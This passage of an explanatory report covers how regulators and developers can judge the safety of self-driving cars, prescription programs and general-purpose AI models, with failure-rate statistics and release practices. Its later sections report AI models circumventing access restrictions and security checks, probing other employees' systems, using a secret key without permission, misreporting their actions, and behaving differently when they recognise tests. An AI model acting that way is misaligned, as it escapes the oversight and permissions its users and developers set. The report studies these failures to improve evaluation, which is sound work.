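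If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so an automated car that hits the pedestrian fails. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the model driver hits them at about 40 kilometres per hour. An automated car that does the same meets the standard, although it ought to do better, because with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds it would hit the pedestrian at about 10 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer can repeat the calculation for thousands of simulated situations and look for any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

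Such a model captures competence better than care. It begins when the pedestrian becomes visible, but a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing children playing between parked cars. At 30 kilometres per hour, the same model driver would stop in about 11 metres and avoid hitting the pedestrian 15 metres away. An automated car could therefore match the reaction model in every test and still drive too fast past a school. To test for care, a manufacturer would need situations that begin earlier and evidence of how attentive people behave in them. That evidence could come from drivers on a track or a panel of driving examiners, although examiners will disagree about the right speed past a school.

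### Waymo's record on the road

Evidence from deployment could answer some questions that tests leave open, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, has published more of it than its rivals. Lin and colleagues cite an early comparison with human drivers that covers 7.14 million driverless miles. A later study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

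The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports required by the federal government. For the human benchmark, they used crash data from the same places, for similar vehicles and roads, and worked out how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They then divided the crashes into 11 types.

The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of such crashes with any reported injury was 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of those in which an airbag went off was 91% below (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were serious-injury crashes of all types taken together. No crash type was significantly more common than among human drivers, although a moderate increase in the rarer types could easily have gone undetected.

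The most obvious criticism is that the researchers work for Waymo. Lin and colleagues point out that this is partly unavoidable, because only the operator knows exactly how far its cars have driven, and calculating a crash rate requires that distance. They recommend openness about methods, and independent replication where possible. Waymo publishes its mileage and the crash reports are public, so outsiders can redo much of the calculation, but they have to take the mileage on trust.

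The human benchmark is open to more technical objections. People don't report every crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes Waymo look safer by comparison. Many human drivers also have older cars without automatic emergency braking. And the benchmark is an average over all drivers, drunk and sober, so it is easier to beat than a competent and careful driver.

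The reduction in intersection injuries is too large for these objections to explain. If the true benchmark were only half as high, either because crashes were overestimated or because careful drivers have half as many as average, the 96% reduction would become 92%, and the lower end of the interval would fall from 87% to 74%. For crash types where the estimated benefit is smaller or the interval is wider, the same correction could remove most of the apparent advantage.

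The record also provides little evidence about driving in snow, because all four cities have mild winters. It combines several versions of the software and ends before much of Waymo's expansion. Even 56.7 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. The study counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance for ten minutes without touching it. California's new reports on immobilised cars should help to document such incidents.

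### How Cruise lost its permits

The California DMV can suspend or restrict a company's permit after granting it. It normally gives a company in commercial service 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars are subject to an open federal recall of the driving system. It can also choose a milder measure, such as reducing the fleet, keeping the cars off the road in bad weather or requiring a safety driver behind the wheel again. The department restores the full permit once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

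The DMV used similar powers under its earlier rules against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later said the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over.

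On 24 October, the department immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, but left its permit to test with a safety driver in place. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not told the officials what the car did after it stopped.

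Cruise had already completed the state's test miles and published figures suggesting that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. A single crash does little to change such a rate, but this one was strong evidence about the whole fleet, because every car ran the same software and would probably have made the same mistake in the same situation. Cruise had to recall the software in 950 cars. When a human driver does something this dangerous, an official learns only about that driver.

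The department might have treated the crash as a fault to correct if it had trusted Cruise's account. Regulators rely on companies for most of their evidence of how the cars perform in use, so a company that withholds information about one event casts doubt on the rest of its data. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

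The new rules would only partly help in a similar case. They require each car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's worst error came after the collision. Officials can demand video of what happened afterwards, but they have to know to ask for it.

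## How many cases without failure are enough?

Utah's agreement lets doctors stop approving renewals in advance after 250 patients, and California lets a company remove the driver from a light test car after 50,000 miles. Neither state has said what failure rate it wants those numbers to rule out. A short calculation shows the lowest failure rate each number could rule out if there were no failures.

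### The rule of three

Suppose a prescription program makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of its renewals, and the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The chance that a single renewal has no dangerous error is 1 − p, and the chance of n such renewals in a row is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 2%, the program would still make no dangerous errors in 100 renewals 13% of the time, so 100 renewals without one are weak evidence against a rate of 2%.

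Statisticians often rule out a rate if it would have produced such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is then the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: n cases without failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

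| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 cases | 25.9% (exact formula) |
| 250 cases | 1.2% |
| 1,250 cases | 0.24% |
| 30,000 cases | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 miles | 1 failure in about 16,700 miles |

A program with no dangerous errors in 250 cases could therefore still make 120 in every 10,000 renewals. The bound is much weaker for any one class of drug. If Utah's 250 patients split evenly among the nine classes, each class would have about 28 patients, and the upper bound on its dangerous error rate would be about 10%.

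The bound means that a program with a true failure rate above 1.2% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.2%.

Each failure raises the number of cases needed. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, about 47,000 with one and about 63,000 with two. Requiring a perfect record can also rule out good systems. A program that fails once in 100,000 cases is ten times better than required, but has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases.

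Two recent papers apply these calculations to AI. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an AI agent act without approval after ten clean approvals, and notes that nobody had derived the number ten. After ten clean approvals, the agent could still be failing a quarter of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests that send a model harmful requests to see whether it complies. If the model complies with none of 520 prompts, the upper bound on its compliance rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that complied with one harmful request in 1,000 would still pass such a test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test suite the paper reviewed has 2,100.

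This arithmetic doesn't determine which failure rate an official should accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework for regulating AI by risk defines acceptable risk as a number. It proposes that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and that the developer then use statistical tests to show that the system meets it. It demonstrates the procedure on an automatic emergency braking system and leaves general-purpose models as an open problem.

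### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

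Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far longer, because the testers have to tell two similar rates apart. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and about 11 billion for an 80% chance. Over 11 billion miles, one would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with the cars, and chance could easily hide a smaller difference. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers would also change in the meantime. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

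Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone. They recommend adding other testing methods and having regulators revise their rules as pilot studies produce evidence.

### What a clean record says about the future

Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

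Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that programmers would need about 340,000 years of running time to find it.

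Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached similar conclusions about the limits of testing. They argue that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without a failure has only about an even chance of running for as long again without one.

This follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m cases will also be clean is:

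(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n cases without failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failure is about one half. A failure rate of one in n is still quite plausible at that point, and at that rate the next n cases would contain one failure on average. After 250 patients without a failure, the assessor could be 95% confident only that the next 13 would also be free of failure.

Even a system with a low failure rate will probably fail at least once if it takes enough actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of an agent that fails in 0.5% of its actions. Over 1,000 unattended actions, it would fail about five times on average and would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

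The aviation figures do not mean that testing is hopeless for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they had claimed that every kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. They complain that readers had taken them to mean one limit for all systems, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

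Many developers could run 30,000 simulated prescription renewals, but a doctor who spent five minutes checking each one would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible, but that this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. A language model could grade the renewals in a few hours, but if it tended to make the same mistakes as the program, 30,000 results without a failure would be very weak evidence that the program is reliable.

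### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three depends on four assumptions: the cases are independent, the test cases resemble future ones, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure.

Cases are not independent if they repeat each other. Suppose the 250 cases were five renewals each for 50 patients, and the program always treated a patient the same way. The record would then contain only 50 separate tests, and the upper bound would rise from 1.2% to about 6%. Similarly, a car that misjudges one wet bend will probably misjudge the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the assumption of independence with a model in which one failure can make another more likely.

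Test cases may also differ from future ones. Suppose a program makes a dangerous error in 1% of blood thinner renewals and never with any other drug. If 2% of the patients in a pilot take blood thinners, the overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, and the program has a 95% chance of handling 250 cases without a failure. At a heart clinic where half the patients take them, the same program fails in 1 in 200 renewals. Differences between users matter too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this claim in its title. If the patients who volunteer for a pilot explain their symptoms unusually well, the pilot will overstate how reliable the program is for other patients.

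An update breaks the third assumption, so on a strict view the count goes back to zero. If a clinic handles 1,000 renewals a month and the developer updates the program every month, no version will reach 30,000 renewals there.

Unnoticed failures weaken the evidence. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, 250 cases with no noticed failures give an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate, instead of 1.2%. If they notice only a tenth, the bound is about 12%.

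Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that it can also be unclear what counts as a failure. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on how they model the other road users. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Such a log would count braking unnecessarily and failing to brake for a pedestrian as one failure each, even though they are very different failures.

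A doctor's review may also change the failure rate. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out, reviewed cases show the failure rate with a reviewer present, but an operator about to remove the reviewer needs the rate without one.

### Getting by with fewer cases

Counting less severe events reduces the number of cases needed, because such events happen more often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were enough to compare injuries, but at the 2013 rate human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. California's 50,000 miles are too few even for crashes, because a car that covered them without one could still have a crash rate about 30 times the human rate.

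Minor events may be a poor guide to serious ones. Human drivers cause about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but the ratio may be different for self-driving cars. If self-driving cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill someone, deaths would rise by 50%. The human crash rate is also uncertain because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true figure of 382.

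Testers can also concentrate on rare, dangerous cases in simulation and then weight the results by how often those cases occur. Suppose 1% of renewal requests involve a risky combination of drugs, and the program never makes a dangerous error in the other 99%. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the program must fail less than once per 100 risky cases. About 300 risky cases without a failure would show this, instead of 30,000 cases of all kinds.

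This saving depends on knowing that the other 99% are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how a mathematical proof can show this for some programs. Testing alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If a proof covers all but 1% of the inputs, testers need only a hundredth as many runs. Proof can work for ordinary code, such as a filter that blocks every drug not on an approved list, but engineers have no comparable proof that a language model will correctly interpret what a patient has typed.

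The weights may also be wrong. If 5% of a clinic's requests involved the risky combination, the same 300 tests would support a bound of only 1 in 2,000. Simulation also cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that simulated driving tests need firmer rules for when to stop testing and how far to trust the simulator.

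Adding a second system to check the first can reduce the testing needed if the two make mistakes independently. If each missed 1 in 100 dangerous renewals, both would then miss the same one only once in 10,000. Showing that each misses no more than 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean cases per system. But two language models that learned from similar text may well misread the same patient. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies AI agents on tasks with several steps, notes that testing such components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system if failures can coincide in any pattern. Butler and Finelli had objected to the same assumption of independence in aviation, where engineers hoped it would hold for separately written programs.

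### Using what is known beforehand

A company that has verified its design carefully has some reason for confidence before the first test mile. The rule of three leaves this out, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for something as rare as a fatal crash, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when the tests produce few or no failures.

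Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its engineering goal. Statisticians then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and use the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driverless cars.

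In the main example, the engineering goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, but the company wants to show only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the worst case that fits the assessor's belief, there is a 90% chance that the car just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The worst case involves only slightly more danger because testing would reveal a much more dangerous car sooner.

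The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. With h for the human death rate per mile and g for the goal, n clean miles multiply the odds by about:

e^(n × (h − g))

Setting this equal to 19/9 gives n = 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident at the start has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by the necessary 171 takes 476 million miles. A sceptical assessor therefore needs more evidence than the standard calculation requires. For a prescription program with a required failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a goal 100 times lower, the same two starting levels of confidence would require about 7,500 and 52,000 cases without failure.

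Failures remove the advantage of a strong prior. If the cars had caused 43 deaths, the assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles to conclude that they were 20% safer than people, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's method. No amount of failure-free driving would justify a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't support one.

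Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no more dangerous can count all the old miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. This is because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Developers of language models, who often release updates, would need good evidence that each version is no worse than the last.

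The method depends on having a good reason for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems turned out to be safe after similar checks. They also note that a car can have a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. But Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proven property of software turned out to be false. Language models have a much shorter history. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related approach to them, using ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. If the range of prior beliefs is wide, though, the conclusion still depends mostly on the tests.

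### Many copies at once

Running many copies of a system shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die over that distance, so the test would expose the public to the risk it was supposed to measure. Copies of a prescription program at 100 clinics could handle 30,000 renewals in a month if each clinic had 300, but a month is too short to reveal a harm that takes half a year to develop. A fault in the program would also affect patients at all 100 clinics at once.

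The operator can limit that danger by expanding the system's use only as fast as the evidence allows. Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' proposal for "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on how confident the assessor can be that the next period will pass without failure. Starting from 250 clean cases and no other evidence, an operator who accepted an even chance of failure at each stage could double the record every time and pass 30,000 cases in seven stages if nothing went wrong. Reaching the same total with 95% confidence at each stage would take more than 90 stages. Bishop and colleagues calculate with conservative Bayesian inference, so good prior evidence could justify larger steps.

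## What do developers learn about general-purpose models only in use?

Doctronic's program has one job, so Utah's officials can at least say what it should do. With a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, users choose the tasks. In one afternoon they may ask it to repair a database, explain a blood test and draft a tenancy agreement. OpenAI cannot list every such task in advance, let alone test the model on each.

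A company that builds a prescription program on the model can narrow the problem by limiting what the program is used for, but OpenAI has to decide whether to let the public use the model for almost anything. It can test for behaviour that would be unacceptable in nearly any task, such as deleting files without permission, then extend access in stages while watching for problems the tests missed.

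### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests and risks that accompanied its release, describes how OpenAI's own employees used the model first. The model had to pass tests of alignment, which is how far a model acts as its developer and users intend, and then go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Automatic monitoring covered all internal work in which the model had tools and alerted people who could stop that work.

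OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release because of its hacking ability. In August, preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that it had. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

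Two days later, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on the model would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defensive work to follow. A developer can therefore phase in a model's functions as well as its users.

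OpenAI continued to monitor the model once people outside the company could use it. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

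Good results at the first organisations to use a model are limited evidence of how it will perform in wider use, because those organisations may be more skilled than later users or give the model different work. Wider access quickly produces far more cases, but developers still need monitoring that detects the failures.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns an unreleased model that can work for very long periods without help. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Limited, monitored use inside the company then revealed a kind of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

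Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and got around a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

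OpenAI gives several reasons why it had missed such behaviour. Tests designed for shorter tasks may end before persistence becomes a problem. Many of the safety controls checked one action at a time, so a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, so good behaviour early in a run is weak evidence of good behaviour many hours later.

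Longer tests might have revealed some of this without giving the model any real work. The contest submission happened during an internal evaluation, so the line between testing and use was not very sharp. OpenAI had no test designed to look for this behaviour, and its staff learned what to look for by watching the model at work.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious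 circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The account describes the failures openly but gives no rates for them. The safeguards' success on the replayed cases is also weak evidence that they will work on new ones, because OpenAI designed them with those incidents in mind. The severity ratings are questionable too. In one "low-severity" case, the model tried, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed.

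OpenAI also could not undo everything by pausing the model. It quickly closed the contest submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This leak of a training method did little damage, though a leak of patient records could be very harmful.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal testing, before release. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the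 bar".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also better at finishing complex tasks. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to work past some error messages to be useful, but it is dangerous if it treats a refusal as another obstacle. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like an improvement. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying base model, investigate the cause and train for the correct behaviour.

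The cancellation is good evidence that tests before release can influence the decision to launch. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which makes its finding more credible than a favourable result from the same tests would have been. Earlier use may have helped with the testing, since OpenAI had begun to build tests from real incidents by July. But the press accounts give no failure rates, and because the public never used the model, nobody can check how well the tests predicted its behaviour.

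### When a model recognises a test

A driving test can show that a learner is able to drive carefully, but not whether they will do so without an examiner beside them. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report attributes part of the evaluation gap to differences between tests and real use. A model may notice these differences and change its behavior in response.

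Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were among the clues.

This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

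If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean test record can be very misleading. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It would then exceed its permissions in only 0.05% of test cases and have a 61% chance of passing 1,000 of them without a failure. After such a result, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, when the true rate in use was 5%.

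Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception and sabotage, met this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

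A model's recognition that it may be in a test can also make a failure harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it recognized that the targets were fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

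Those attacks were simulated, so they did not reach real systems. In July 2026, however, according to Fortune (2026), agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know until a week later. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly.

### Tests built from records of real use

Building a test from real use makes it harder for a model to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI start with conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release,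 the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to see how far off the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared the replay method with two alternatives. One was to use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

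| Measure | Replay method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times (several models) | 92% | 54% (difficult prompts) |
| Closer forecast, 9 kinds of disallowed content (GPT-5.4) | 6 | 3 (difficult prompts) |
| Closer forecast, all 20 kinds of misbehaviour (GPT-5.4) | 11 | 9 (previous rate) |
| Closer forecast, the 11 kinds that changed by at least 1.5 times (GPT-5.4) | 8 | 3 (previous rate) |

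The first row is impressive because guessing at random would get half of the directions right. The third is less encouraging because, when Williams and colleagues scored all 20 forecasts together, the replay method was not significantly better than assuming no change. The method's advantage is in spotting the rates that are about to change, which developers most need to know about.

The errors varied widely in size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.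 They trace most of their large errors to differences that engineers can reduce between the replay software and the real product.

Other limits are harder to remove. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also can't contain the tasks that people will invent for a more capable model. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on the models, so a law firm or clinic can learn little from it about its own kind of use.

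Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a version of the method to test it on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Another model simulated the responses of Astra's tools, because giving an untested model access to live systems would be dangerous. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. "Serious" means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the model was investigating duplicate notifications and used a service's secret key to read messages without asking permission.

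The difference between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the new model probably behaves better on such tasks. It still had about one serious flag in every 1,600 tasks. OpenAI cautions that the results are mainly evidence about use inside the company.

Replayed work was also distinguishable from real work. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either GPT-6 Astra or the original model had shown such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check only catches suspicions that the models mention, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

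### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside researchers can rarely run such tests on recent records, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent records. Developers therefore have the best evidence about their own models, and they also decide whether to release them.

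In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Evaluators with lasting access could read the monitoring records, decide for themselves which failures were of low severity, and compare a developer's forecasts with what happened after release, none of which Apollo could do in three days.

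The pledge left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and to whom they would report. These details matter because an evaluator who depends on a company for both money and access has a reason to be lenient. Redactions are another difficulty. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff for a review of how fast its AI development was accelerating, then redacted much of the report, which METR published in November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they were needed to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He described the review as separate from the promised embedded evaluators.

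Before any embedded evaluators had started at OpenAI, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak co-wrote the replay study. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators will need employees who feel free to talk to them, because even someone with full access to a company's records has to know where to look.

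## Where does the comparison with human learning fail?

When state officials license a doctor, they assume without testing that someone who can pass the exam can also do the many easier things it leaves out, that she will learn from her mistakes, and that she will still know next year what she knows today. They can't assume any of this about an AI system. But some of the differences make an AI system easier to certify than a person.

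### Exams that predict patients' deaths

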